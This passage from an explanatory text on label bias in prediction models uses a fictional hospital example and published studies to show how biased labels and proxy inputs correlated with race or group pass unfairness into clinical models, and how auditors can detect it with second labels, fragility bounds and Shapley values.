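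They trained a separate model on each label and on the true outcome, and every model had the group as an input. The model trained on the biased label satisfied sufficiency for that label but violated it for the true outcome and both unbiased labels. The model trained on the true outcome satisfied sufficiency for both unbiased labels but violated it for the biased one. An auditor who had only the biased label would therefore have approved the unfair model and rejected the fair one.

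Further simulations with a label that came before the outcome gave the same pattern. In one, both available labels were biased, and the model trained on the truth failed when tested against either. Failing against two different labels therefore does not prove that a model is unfair.

### Adding race to a cost model

The same researchers then studied the cost label discussed earlier, which understates how much care Black patients need. They used synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues released to imitate their real patients, with 48,784 patient-years (one patient observed for one year) and 160 variables. They trained a linear model to predict medical cost, which they treated as the biased label, and treated the number of active chronic conditions as the unbiased one.

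Without race as an input, the model failed on both labels. At the 55th percentile of the score, where doctors begin to consider patients for extra care, Black patients had lower costs than White patients but more chronic conditions. Someone who looked only at cost would have concluded that the model scored Black patients too high.

The standard correction is to give the model the missing information. With race as an input, Black and White patients at the 55th percentile had equal costs, and the model approximately satisfied sufficiency for cost. But the gap in chronic conditions between the two groups grew.

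Adding race as an input to a model that predicts cost removes an error that had partly offset the label's bias. Black patients cost less than White patients with similar claims. A model without race has no input that separates the two groups, so it predicts a cost in between, which is too high for Black patients and too low for White patients. The overestimate made up for part of what the cost label leaves out about Black patients' needs. Including race lowers Black patients' scores, so those who still reach a given score are sicker than before. In the real data, Black patients cost $1,144 less a year than White patients, even when they had the same specific illnesses.

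The fictional hospital shows the same effect. A model with no inputs predicts 17.5% for everyone, which is 2.5 points too low for group B. If the developers add group membership as an input, the prediction for group B falls to 15%, and the error doubles to 5 points. Adding group membership can therefore do harm when the label is biased, even though it helps when an input is mismeasured.

### What a second label can prove

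In both experiments, a second label exposed the bias. How much it can prove depends on its place in the causal diagram. Suppose the second label, Y₂, is an unbiased effect of the true outcome. Let β be the share of true cases that have a positive second label, and α the share of non-cases that do. Both shares are the same in every group, so among patients with a given score,

P(Y₂ = 1 | S, G) = α + (β − α) × P(Y = 1 | S, G).

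The gap between the groups in the second label equals the gap in the true outcome multiplied by β − α. A gap in the second label therefore proves a gap in the true outcome. Finding no gap proves less, because β − α may be close to zero. In the simulation it was about 0.2 for the better unbiased label and below 0.1 for the noisier one. A true gap of ten points would appear as roughly two points in the better label and less than one in the noisier one, differences that an auditor with a few hundred patients would probably miss.

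The table gives the inferences that Mhasawade and colleagues derive for the different kinds of label. "Pass" means that the model satisfies sufficiency.

| Label used for the test | Always valid | Valid only with further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, caused by the outcome | Fails on the label, so fails on the truth | Passes on the label, so passes on the truth |
| Unbiased, precedes the outcome | Passes on the label, so passes on the truth | Fails on the label, so fails on the truth |
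| Biased, in either position | None | Passes on the label, so fails on the truth |

The further assumptions are that the label carries enough information about the outcome and that separate influences do not cancel exactly. Mhasawade and colleagues leave the precise form of these assumptions to later work. The fictional model that uses only group membership is an exception to the last row, because it passes the test on the biased label and also satisfies sufficiency for the true outcome. Failing the test on a biased label is not evidence that a model is fair, since the cost model without race failed on both labels.

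### How could anyone know that a label is unbiased?

Mhasawade and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs at least one unbiased label, and that they do not know whether anyone could identify a biased label without one. This is a serious limitation because if two labels differ on which group is sicker, the difference shows that at least one is misleading, but not which one. Calling chronic conditions the unbiased label is a medical judgement that no calculation in the re-analysis supports.

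The fictional hospital has a good second label, because an arterial blood gas test measures oxygen without the device. Suppose the hospital gave this test to 200 randomly chosen patients with negative labels from each group. It would expect to find no missed cases in group A and about 12 in group B. The hospital must choose the patients randomly, because doctors' decisions about whom to test could bias the second label too.

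Many outcomes have no reference test comparable to a blood gas test. For these, Petersen and colleagues suggest consulting medical experts, checking some of the records in more detail, comparing the label with other health outcomes, or running a dedicated experiment. They also mention algorithms that estimate label errors from the data, but these work only if their assumptions about the errors are correct.

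In the original cost study, blood pressure and laboratory values supported the count of diagnoses. Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher than that of White patients with the same score, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. But clinics can still measure these values only in patients who attend.

### When the better label also depends on access to care

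A count of chronic conditions has the same problem, but worse, because it includes only diagnosed conditions. In the cost study, Black patients were sicker than White patients but had fewer outpatient visits (4.31 a year versus 4.94), so their doctors had fewer chances to notice and record an illness.

*Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024) measured how much illness such records miss. The study used data from All of Us, an American research programme that links health records to surveys, and compared the conditions 134,513 participants reported with those in their records. People who had delayed care or struggled to afford it had significantly more missing diagnoses for 29 of 37 conditions. Among participants who reported hypertension, the diagnosis was missing for 47% of those with poor access and 41% of the others.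 For depression, the figures were 64% and 60%.

If we accept these reports as the truth, recorded diagnoses are biased labels. Among people who have hypertension, the diagnosis is recorded for 53% of those with poor access and 59% of the rest. Black and Hispanic participants were more likely to have poor access, so a similar difference by race is likely, although these figures do not measure it.

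The conclusion about cost still holds if records miss more illness in Black patients, because the true gap in health at a given score is then larger than the recorded one. For example, if the records had missed 15% of Black patients' conditions and 10% of White patients', the recorded averages of 4.8 and 3.8 at the 97th percentile would correspond to true averages of about 5.6 and 4.2, a gap of 1.4 conditions instead of 1.0.

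A second label can be useful even when it is biased, if we know the direction of its error. If it understates one group's illness more than the other's, and that group still looks sicker at the same score, then the group really is sicker. But if the records had shown equal numbers of conditions, Black patients might still have been sicker. A label that exaggerates a group's illness could also create a false gap. Emergency visits might do this, since people who cannot easily see a regular doctor may go to an emergency department instead. Black patients in the cost study made 0.35 such visits a year and White patients 0.19, and some of that difference probably reflects access to care.

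Patients' own reports are also imperfect. Zink and colleagues note that people may not recognise a medical term or may not want to disclose a stigmatised condition. Drug use disorder, for instance, appeared more often in the records than in the survey. The comparison could also miss part of the difference they were looking for, because people usually learn that they have hypertension from a clinician, and someone who never sees one may have the condition without reporting it or having it on record.

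In the same study, Zink and colleagues trained a model to predict new cases of type 2 diabetes within two years, and the problem returned when they evaluated it. The model identified 66.4% of cases among people with standard access to care and 57.0% among people who had delayed care. But a "case" was a recorded diagnosis, and the researchers could not check whether the records were right, so the model's true performance for people with poor access remains unknown.

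### Testing without a trustworthy label

If no label is known to be unbiased, an auditor can still ask how wrong the labels would have to be to change the result. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) presents a general method for this. The auditor sets a limit on the share of wrong labels, and software finds the highest and lowest values of a fairness measure consistent with the data and that limit.

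In the fictional hospital, the labels show a rate of illness of 20% in group A and 15% in group B. Suppose an auditor knows only that at most 2.5% of all labels are wrong, or 50 in 2,000. If all 50 errors are missed cases in group B, both groups have a true rate of 20%. If all 50 are false positives in group B, its true rate is 10%. Labels that are 97.5% correct are therefore compatible both with equal rates of illness and with a rate twice as high in group A. If the auditor also knows that the device has no false positives and misses nobody in group A, group B's true rate must lie between 15% and 20%.

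Fawkes and colleagues applied their method to 14 commonly used fairness datasets and found that even small amounts of bias could make a fairness result meaningless. Predictive parity was among the most fragile measures. It requires positive predictions to be correct equally often in each group, and is closely related to sufficiency. Comparing each group's share of positive predictions was the most robust measure, but it does not use the outcome at all. These are worst cases, and real errors may do less damage. Assumptions about the errors narrow the range of possible results, but wrong assumptions give false confidence, so the researchers recommend starting with as few as possible.

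Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a test that needs no unbiased label. A model passes only if its scores predict every acceptable label better than they predict something the model should not be predicting, such as race. In a university admissions example, the model passed for gender, but the test could not establish the same for race. Coston treats such a result as inconclusive, not as proof of a fault.

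The fictional model that uses only the group would fail this test, because its two scores identify the group exactly but predict the label poorly. If the hospital found inputs that predicted the device's labels perfectly, a model using them would pass, because its scores would carry much more information about the labels than about the group. But that model would still miss a quarter of the true cases in group B.

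## How a correlated input passes label bias to the model

The fictional hospital's model receives only Z, which records whether a patient attends a particular clinic, and not the patient's group. Of every 1,000 patients with Z = yes, 200 belong to group A and 800 to group B. The device labels 40 of the 200 and 120 of the 800 as having low oxygen, 160 in all. Of every 1,000 patients with Z = no, 800 belong to group A and 200 to group B, and the device labels 160 and 30 of them as having low oxygen, 190 in all. A model fitted to these labels predicts a 16% rate of low oxygen for "yes" and 19% for "no", though the true rate is 20% for both. Training worked correctly, because clinic attendance does help to predict these labels.

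### Splitting the label into truth and error

Let D be the error in a label, so that Y′ = Y + D. D is −1 for a missed case, +1 for a false alarm and 0 for a correct label. The best possible model is the lookup table of average labels, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. If X stands for all of a patient's inputs and E[ ] for an average, then

E[Y′ | X] = E[Y | X] + E[D | X].

The first term on the right is the true risk, which the hospital wants to predict. The second is the average label error among patients with those inputs. The training data contain only the sum, so fitting a model to them cannot separate the two terms.

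Now suppose that the average error depends only on the group. It is d_A in group A and d_B in group B, whatever the patient's inputs. Write π(X) for the probability that a patient with inputs X belongs to group B. The second term becomes

E[D | X] = d_A + (d_B − d_A) × π(X).

The model's predictions therefore contain an estimate of group membership, even though group is neither an input nor a training target. This estimate, π, is multiplied by d_B − d_A, the difference in average error between the groups. In the fictional hospital, d_A is 0 and d_B is −5 percentage points. π is 0.8 for patients who attend the clinic and 0.2 for the others, so the model subtracts 4 points from its predictions for clinic patients and 1 point from its predictions for the others.

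The derivation assumes that the model fits well and that, within a group, label errors do not depend on the inputs. The first assumption can fail when there are few patients or when the training method shrinks weak effects towards zero. The model may then use a proxy input less than the formula implies, and more data of the same kind will bring it closer to the formula. Undertesting often violates the second assumption, because the symptoms that prompt a test can predict label errors even among patients in the same group.

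### How much of the gap comes through

In group B, the model predicts 16% for 80% of patients and 19% for the other 20%, which averages 16.6%. In group A the shares are reversed, and the average is 18.4%. The 1.8-point gap between these averages is the label bias passed to the model, and it equals 36% of the 5-point gap in the labels.

The 36% has a simple interpretation. According to the formula, the gap between the groups' average predictions is the label gap multiplied by the difference in average π:

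transmitted gap = (d_B − d_A) × (E[π | group B] − E[π | group A]).

To see what the last factor measures, code membership as G = 1 for group B and G = 0 for group A. Because π is the average of G among patients with the same inputs, the covariance of π with G equals the variance of π. For a variable that is only ever 0 or 1, that covariance also equals the variance of G multiplied by the difference in average π between the groups. Setting the two expressions equal gives

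E[π | group B] − E[π | group A] = Var(π) / Var(G).

The right-hand side is R², the share of the variance in group membership that the inputs explain. In the fictional hospital, π is 0.8 half the time and 0.2 half the time, so its variance is 0.09. The variance of G is 0.25, so R² is 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36.

An input unrelated to the group explains none of this variance and transmits none of the label gap, while an input that reveals the group exactly transmits the entire gap, even if it isn't named "group". Inputs that only partly reveal the group can transmit more of the gap together than separately. If the hospital had a second input just like the clinic, with 80% of group B and 20% of group A answering "yes" and the two answers unrelated within each group, the share would rise from 36% to 53%.

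| Inputs given to the model | Average prediction, group A | Average prediction, group B | Share of the label gap transmitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or only inputs unrelated to the group | 17.5% | 17.5% | 0% |
| Clinic | 18.4% | 16.6% | 36% |
| Clinic and a second input like it | 18.8% | 16.2% | 53% |
| Group | 20% | 15% | 100% |

The two averages in every row have the same midpoint, 17.5%. The 50 missing cases lower the average prediction by 2.5 percentage points whichever inputs the developers choose. The inputs determine only how that underestimate is divided between the groups. Removing every proxy input would close the gap between the groups, but it would leave everyone's risk underestimated.

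Group averages also hide what happens to individual patients. The 200 patients in group A who attend the clinic receive a prediction of 16%, 4 points below their true risk, although their own labels are all correct. The 200 patients in group B who don't attend receive 19%, only 1 point below their true risk. If the hospital ordered a blood test for everyone with a prediction of at least 18%, it would test none of these group A patients and all of these group B patients.

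The share transmitted depends partly on how common group B is, so it can't be determined from the AUC used earlier to measure proxy strength. The clinic's AUC is 0.80 and its share is 36%. If group B made up only a tenth of the patients, the AUC would still be 0.80, but the share would fall to 17%. Even a patient who attends the clinic would then be more likely to belong to group A than to group B, so the model would lower that patient's prediction by less.

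### When the error grows with the risk

A device that misses cases can only err on patients who have the condition, so it makes more errors where the true risk is higher. Let r(X) be the true risk, the same in both groups for given inputs, and let m be the share of group B's true cases that the labels miss. If the labels miss none in group A,

E[Y′ | X] = r(X) × (1 − m × π(X)).

With m = 0.25, this gives the same 16% and 19% as before, because Z is unrelated to true risk. The results differ once the model has an input that is related to true risk, such as the breathing-rate bands from the earlier example. If breathing rate is unrelated to group and clinic, predictions for patients at the clinic fall from 15% to 12% for slow breathers and from 25% to 20% for fast breathers. Everyone at the clinic loses a fifth of their predicted risk, so the patients at highest risk lose the most percentage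 points. The transmitted share is still 36%, but it would change if the inputs that predict group also predicted risk.

*The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) derives a more general version for images that also allows the groups to differ in true risk. In this version, each prediction is a weighted average of what a separate model for each group would predict. Each group's weight is the probability, given the image, that the patient belongs to that group.

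They tested this by relabelling a random quarter of the positive cases in one group as negative, the same fraction that the fictional device misses. They did so for eleven combinations of dataset and patient characteristic, covering skin photographs, retinal images and chest X-rays. The AUC for recognising the group ranged from 0.64 for sex in retinal images to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. They then compared models trained on the altered labels with models trained on the original ones, testing both against the original labels.

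When the AUC for recognising the group was below 0.9, neither group lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy. Above that level, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as membership became easier to recognise from the images, while the other group was mostly unharmed.

At low AUCs, label bias can still distort predictions without changing accuracy, because accuracy measures only whether a prediction falls on the correct side of a cut-off, usually 50%. For example, a patient in the mislabelled group might have a true risk of 60%. If the model identifies the group perfectly, the prediction falls to 45%, and the model classifies the patient as healthy. If it cannot identify the group at all, and the groups are equally large, the prediction falls to 52.5%. This is still too low, but it is above the cut-off, so accuracy does not change.

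In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of cut-off can add to the harm from biased labels. Their model classified breast tissue in mammograms as dense or not dense. They grouped the images by the manufacturer of the imaging machine, which a second model could identify perfectly. For one manufacturer at a time, they changed the label from dense to not dense for 30% of the patients in the less extreme of the two dense categories. They chose the cut-off so that the model would classify 10% of the images labelled not dense as dense. The table gives the share of truly dense images that the model classified as dense when the labels used to choose the cut-off had the same bias as the training labels.

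| Manufacturer with biased labels | Fujifilm (3% of images) | GE (8%) | Hologic (89%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 91.4% | 91.5% |
| Fujifilm | 72.8% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| GE | 93.1% | 72.6% | 90.1% |
| Hologic | 84.4% | 82.8% | 51.8% |

When the bias affected a small group, the harm stayed almost entirely within that group, as the formula predicts for a group the model can recognise. For comparison, Stanley and colleagues divided the images into three random groups, which no model could tell apart, and biased the labels of one. All three groups then fell from about 91% to about 83%.

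Fujifilm and GE images had correct labels but still lost 8 or 9 points in the last row of the table because the cut-off was chosen using biased labels. Many dense Hologic images were labelled "not dense", so their high scores looked like false alarms, and the cut-off rose to exclude them. The loss therefore doesn't contradict the formula. With a cut-off chosen on correct labels, the same model found 94% of dense images from Fujifilm and GE and 90% of those from Hologic. A hospital with biased records would normally have only the biased labels for choosing a cut-off.

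### Injecting a known bias

Jones and colleagues changed real labels and measured the loss in accuracy. A stricter test is to add a known amount of bias to the labels and check whether the predictions move by the amount the formula gives. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran such a test outside medicine in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, using 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and most scores lay between 10 and 17. The researchers treated these scores as the true labels. They then created biased labels by adding an average of b points to men's scores and subtracting an average of b points from women's, with b between 0 and 2.5.

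The model did not receive the applicant's gender. Its main inputs were text embeddings of the résumés, essays, reference letters and transcripts. A text embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. These numbers predicted applicants' gender almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.6%.

To measure the model's bias, Isley and colleagues borrowed a method from studies of job discrimination, in which researchers send employers identical applications under different names. They had a language model produce a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns, titles and similar cues. The bias is the average difference between the predictions for the two versions. Their formula for it is

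bias = baseline + 2b × (average change in the estimated probability that the applicant is male).

Like the fictional hospital's formula, the second term multiplies the difference in label error between the groups by a measure of how clearly the inputs reveal the group. The baseline is the bias of a model trained on the unaltered scores. The average change in probability was 0.91, so the model should reproduce 91% of the gap the researchers injected. At b = 2.5, that gap is 5 points, and the formula gives about 4.6 points in favour of men before adding the baseline.

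The measured bias broadly followed this line as b increased. If the programme admitted the 20% of applicants with the highest predictions, the share of women would fall to almost zero at b = 2.5, and the average true score of those admitted would also fall.

The close agreement is to be expected, because Isley and colleagues used ridge regression, whose predictions are a linear function of the training labels, and they prove that the formula holds almost exactly for such models. Random forests, which average many decision trees and are not linear in this way, also reproduced the bias but followed the formula less closely. A more informative test used a different embedding. Gender was almost as easy to recover from it, with an AUC of 98.2%, but the change in probability was only 0.67, and the models reproduced correspondingly less of the injected bias. This again shows that the AUC is a poor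 guide to how much bias a model will transmit.

The 91% is not directly comparable with the fictional hospital's 36%, because Isley and colleagues compared two versions of the same application, whereas the 36% compares the averages of two groups of patients. The equivalent test in the hospital is to switch one patient's clinic input from "no" to "yes", which lowers the prediction by 3 points, or 60% of the label gap. The gap between group averages is smaller because a fifth of each group has the clinic input that is more common in the other group.

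When the researchers replaced names, pronouns and other markers with neutral ones before computing the embeddings, a model could still predict gender from them with an AUC of 81.3%.

### The same pattern from correct labels

At baseline, the model trained on the unaltered scores rated the male version of an application 0.64 points lower than the female version, with a margin of error of 0.56. The embeddings may have left out something that mattered for the scores and was more common among women. Isley and colleagues think this explanation is more likely than the admissions officers favouring women.

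Suppose that female applicants more often have experience in public service, that the officers value this experience, and that the embeddings capture it poorly. Signs of gender then help predict the score because they stand in for the missing information. Isley and colleagues show that the bias of a linear model depends on how far each input shifts when an application changes from female to male, and on how much weight the model gives that input. An input can receive weight because it predicts errors in the labels or because it stands in for an omitted cause of the true outcome.

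Further evidence supports their explanation. Models given a broader set of inputs, including details of academic performance that the embeddings captured poorly, had almost no baseline bias. After adjustment for those details, the 0.17-point difference between the officers' scores for men and women was not statistically significant.

Isley and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a hiring model at Amazon that reportedly marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The usual explanation is that past hiring decisions were biased against women. But a model trained on fair decisions could have behaved the same way if it lacked some relevant fact correlated with gender. The researchers claim only that the penalty on the word does not show which explanation is correct.

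The same ambiguity could arise at the fictional hospital. If its device made no errors and only 15% of group B truly had low oxygen, for some reason the inputs didn't capture, the model would again predict 16% for patients at the clinic and 19% for everyone else.

### How much clinical data reveals about the group

Even readings from a bedside monitor can carry some information about a patient's race. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could predict race from the heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation of American intensive care patients. The researchers compared 844 Black patients with 844 White patients of similar age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. The best model had an AUC of 0.74. When they matched patients on exact age, which left 1,064 patients, the AUC was 0.78, so small differences in age do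 not explain the result.

The pulse oximeter readings contributed much of the signal. The AUC was 0.72 with heart rate, breathing rate and oximeter readings, but only 0.60 when arterial oxygen measurements replaced the oximeter readings. The median oximeter reading was 99% in Black patients and 98% in White patients, while the arterial medians were almost equal, at 97.6% and 97.4%. The oximeter's error therefore makes its readings a proxy for race. If a hospital also took its labels from an oximeter, readings at admission could help a model predict whose low oxygen the device would later miss.

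Measurements taken through an arterial line, which avoid the known problems of oximeters and arm cuffs, still gave an AUC of 0.64, so oximeter error is not the whole explanation. The researchers could not identify the source of the remaining signal, but suggest that doctors' choice of which patients receive an arterial line may contribute. Among patients with heart failure, however, the best-tuned model did no better than chance.

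When the groups are equally large, an AUC of 0.74 means that the scores explain roughly a fifth of the variance in group membership, although the exact figure depends on their distribution. If label errors depended only on race, a well-fitted model that used these vital signs would pass on about a fifth of the label gap. The share would be lower in the full set of patients because only 10% were Black.

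Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task that radiologists generally consider impossible. The AUC was 0.91–0.99 for chest X-rays, 0.87–0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. In most cases, a ninth of a chest X-ray was enough to predict race almost as well as from the entire image.

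The researchers looked for an ordinary explanation, such as body build or diagnosis, but found none. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, recorded diagnoses reached at most 0.61, and age, sex, diagnoses and body build together reached only 0.65. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a later study of numerical features computed from images, also found demographic information among patients with the same diagnosis, although its detection methods agreed only moderately with one another.

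Heart ultrasound gave a different result. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained a model on almost 100,000 ultrasound videos from one hospital system and tested it on another. Its AUC was 0.85 for sex but only 0.63–0.71 for race. When they changed the mix of patients in the training data so that race coincided more or less often with age or sex, the AUC for race varied between 0.53 and 0.85. They concluded that the model may predict race largely from other characteristics that are distributed unevenly between racial groups.

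This disagreement matters more for claims about race and the body than for label bias. π(X) and the transmitted share are the same whether an image reveals race directly or through age and past illness. But how the image reveals race does affect how well a result applies elsewhere, because a proxy that depends on the local mix of patients may transmit much of the label gap in one hospital and little in another.

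### Information that is present but unused

These studies show that a model trained to find race can find it, but none shows that a *disease* model uses race. The formula multiplies π(X), which describes what the inputs reveal about the group, by the difference in label error, so π(X) affects a prediction only when that difference isn't zero. If the fictional hospital's labels were correct, the clinic would still predict the group just as well, but the model would predict 20% for everyone.

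Researchers often test whether a trained disease model uses race by freezing all of it except the last layer and training a new last layer to predict race. If the new layer succeeds, the frozen part must carry information about race. A model must carry this information in order to use it, but carrying it is not evidence of use, because networks never trained on X-rays carry it too. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) found that features from a disease model predicted race with AUCs of 0.78–0.80 on one set of chest X-rays. Features from a network trained on everyday photographs did equally well, and even a network with random, untrained settings reached 0.67–0.75.

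Glocker and colleagues then looked for patterns by race in the disease model's features and outputs. They found no strong evidence that the model relied on race, but warned that their visual method could miss weak relations. Some of their statistical tests found associations between race and the model's outputs.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested more directly whether predictions rely on patient characteristics. They took the features that six general-purpose image models computed from chest X-rays, removed the part that could linearly predict a given characteristic, and measured how much worse the remaining part predicted ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs.

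| Characteristic | AUC for recognising it | Loss in AUC for the findings after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was the hardest of the three for the models to recognise, but it had the largest effect. Across 24 characteristics, the strength of a characteristic's association with the finding in the labels explained about half of the variation in the loss, and how easily the models could recognise the characteristic explained almost nothing more. This fits the formula, in which a model uses information about a group only to the extent that the group helps to predict the label.

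*Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* (Shivanna, Spannaus and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for text. The study used 3.5 million pathology reports and a model that identifies from each report where in the body the cancer began. The model summarises each report in 400 numbers. Only 12 of these were in both the top 50 for predicting the cancer's site and the top 50 for predicting race, and removing them reduced accuracy by 0.07%. The researchers describe this as a test of one possible route. Information about race seems to be spread thinly over many of the numbers, so removing 12 would leave most of it in place.

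Both results are weaker evidence against transmitted label bias than they appear. They measure how much worse a model predicts the *recorded labels* without the information, and that loss can be small even when the bias is substantial. In the fictional hospital, a model whose only input is the clinic predicts the labels with an AUC of 0.526. Removing the clinic lowers the AUC by only 0.026, to 0.5, yet the clinic transmits 36% of the label gap. Adding the group itself, which transmits the whole gap, would raise the AUC only to 0.543. If the model also had an informative X-ray, removing the clinic would probably lower the AUC even less.

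Another limit is that Kim and colleagues removed only the information about race that a linear model could use. A small neural network could still recover race from what was left, with an AUC of 0.91. They studied linear models trained on fixed features, so their results may not hold for the many clinical systems whose developers retrain the entire network.

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that models that detect disease in X-rays, skin images and eye images encode substantial information about age, sex and race, and links this to unequal performance between groups. This link could have other causes, since a group may be easier to recognise where its disease looks different. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* therefore proposes varying how strongly a model encodes a characteristic and checking whether the model's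 fairness changes.

Jones and colleagues, who applied the frozen-layer test to all their models, provide the evidence closest to the mechanism derived here. Among models trained on labels that missed cases in one group, those whose images revealed more about the group also encoded significantly more information about it. Models trained on the original labels showed no such significant association. Both sets of models used the same images, so the change in labels must have produced the difference.

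A single model can also recognise a group without acting on it. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) switched off selected internal features of a language model that associated certain professions with a race or gender. The model then gave fewer stereotyped answers but still recognised the race or gender that a name suggested. The same kind of intervention made its answers about education more biased, so such interventions do not reliably separate recognising a group from acting on it.

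Jones and colleagues, like Isley and colleagues, could attribute a change in their models to label bias because they had created the bias themselves and could train a second model without it. A hospital with only its own records has no such model for comparison.

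## Tracing the bias to an input with Shapley values

A hospital with only its own records can still examine its model using *feature attribution* methods, which divide a prediction among the model's inputs and so might show which input carries the bias. The most widely used of these methods rely on Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members. When the method is applied to a model, the inputs take the place of the team members and the prediction takes the place of the earnings.

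### Dividing one prediction

Imagine learning a patient's inputs one at a time. Before the first one, the best guess at the model's prediction is its average over all patients. Each new input moves the guess, and the last one brings it to the patient's actual prediction. How far an input moves the guess can depend on what we already know, so the Shapley value averages the movement over every possible order:

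φ_j = (1 / n!) × Σ_R [v(K_R ∪ {j}) − v(K_R)].

Here n is the number of inputs, R runs through all n! orders, and K_R is the set of inputs that come before input j in order R. The *value function* v(K) is the expected prediction when we know only the inputs in K.

One version of the fictional hospital's model receives two inputs, breathing rate and clinic attendance. It predicts 12%, 16% and 20% for slow, medium and fast breathers who attend the clinic, and 14.25%, 19% and 23.75% for those who don't. We can calculate the Shapley values for a fast breather who attends the clinic.

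| What we know about the patient | Expected prediction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.5% |
| Attends the clinic | 16% |
| Breathes fast | 21.875% |
| Both | 20% |

Learning the clinic first lowers the guess by 1.5 points. Learning it second lowers the guess by 1.875 points, because this model subtracts more from patients at higher risk. The clinic's Shapley value is the average of the two, about −1.69. Breathing rate adds 4.375 points if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its value is about +4.19. The two values sum to +2.5, the difference between this patient's prediction of 20% and the average of 17.5%. Shapley values add up this way for every patient and every model.

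Twenty inputs can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways, so software has to take shortcuts. The usual choice is SHAP, which is based on a 2017 paper by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee.

### What an absent input means

A model can't make a prediction with an input missing, so anyone who computes v(K) must decide what to put in the gap. There are two common choices. The *interventional* version (also called marginal) fills the gap with values drawn from the whole patient population, ignoring what we know about this patient:

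v(K) = E[f(x_K, X_rest)].

The *conditional* version (also called observational) draws them only from patients who share the known values:

v(K) = E[f(X) | X_K = x_K].

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that the two agree only when the inputs are independent. The choice between them made no difference above because breathing rate is unrelated to the clinic, but it makes a large difference for an input that correlates with the group.

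The earlier model, whose only input is the clinic, predicts 19 − 3Z per cent, where Z = 1 for patients who attend and 0 for the rest. Suppose an auditor includes the patient's group as a second input, although the model never uses it. In the interventional version, the group gets a value of exactly zero, because changing it can't change the prediction. In the conditional version, patients in group B are more likely to attend the clinic, so learning that a patient is in group B lowers the expected prediction from 17.5% to 16.6%. If the auditor already knows whether the patient attends, learning the group changes nothing. The Shapley value averages these two changes, −0.9 and 0, so every patient in group B gets a group value of −0.45 points.

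Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in data from an American health survey. They fitted a linear model to predict death within five years for 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body-mass index was not an input, so its interventional Shapley value was zero. The conditional calculation gave it credit because heavier people tend to have larger waists, and gave relatively less to the model's actual inputs.

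This is not necessarily a mistake. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) argue in *Null importance* that an input can be important in one sense and irrelevant in another. The group is functionally irrelevant to the formula 19 − 3Z, which doesn't contain it, but it is statistically related to the predictions, which are lower on average in group B. Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional values could reveal when a model depends implicitly on a characteristic that its developers left out, though they concede that simpler checks, such as correlations, can do this too. In the hospital, the simpler check is to compare the two groups' average predictions.

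An auditor can't clear a model of bias from the group's own Shapley value alone, whether interventional or conditional. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where both values are zero. An input takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, the group is defined by the input's square, and a linear model uses only the input. The group's interventional value is zero because the model doesn't use the group. Its conditional value is zero because the input averages zero in each group. Yet the predictions are more spread out in one group than in the other.

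Which version to use depends on the question. Chen and colleagues tested both on a model of loan defaults by moving up to ten of each applicant's highest-ranked inputs to their average values. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much further, because it ranks only inputs that the model uses. In a second test, they simulated a drug response caused by 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated cluster and ignore the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the true causes. Tracing transmitted label bias is closer to the loan problem, because the hospital wants to know which input its model is using. Recent releases of SHAP's method for tree-based models also default to the interventional version, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), while the shapr package offers the conditional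 one. Values below are interventional unless otherwise noted.

### From one patient to a gap between groups

A Shapley value explains one patient's prediction, whereas label bias is a difference between groups. Lundberg, in *Explaining Quantitative Measures of Fairness*, a workshop paper from 2020, connects the two with a simple step. Each prediction equals the overall average plus the patient's Shapley values. If we average both sides within each group and subtract, the overall average drops out:

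E[f | B] − E[f | A] = Σ_j (E[φ_j | B] − E[φ_j | A]).

The left side is the *demographic parity difference*, the gap between the groups in average prediction. The right side divides this gap into one part per input. The auditor needs each patient's group to calculate these parts, even though the model doesn't use it.

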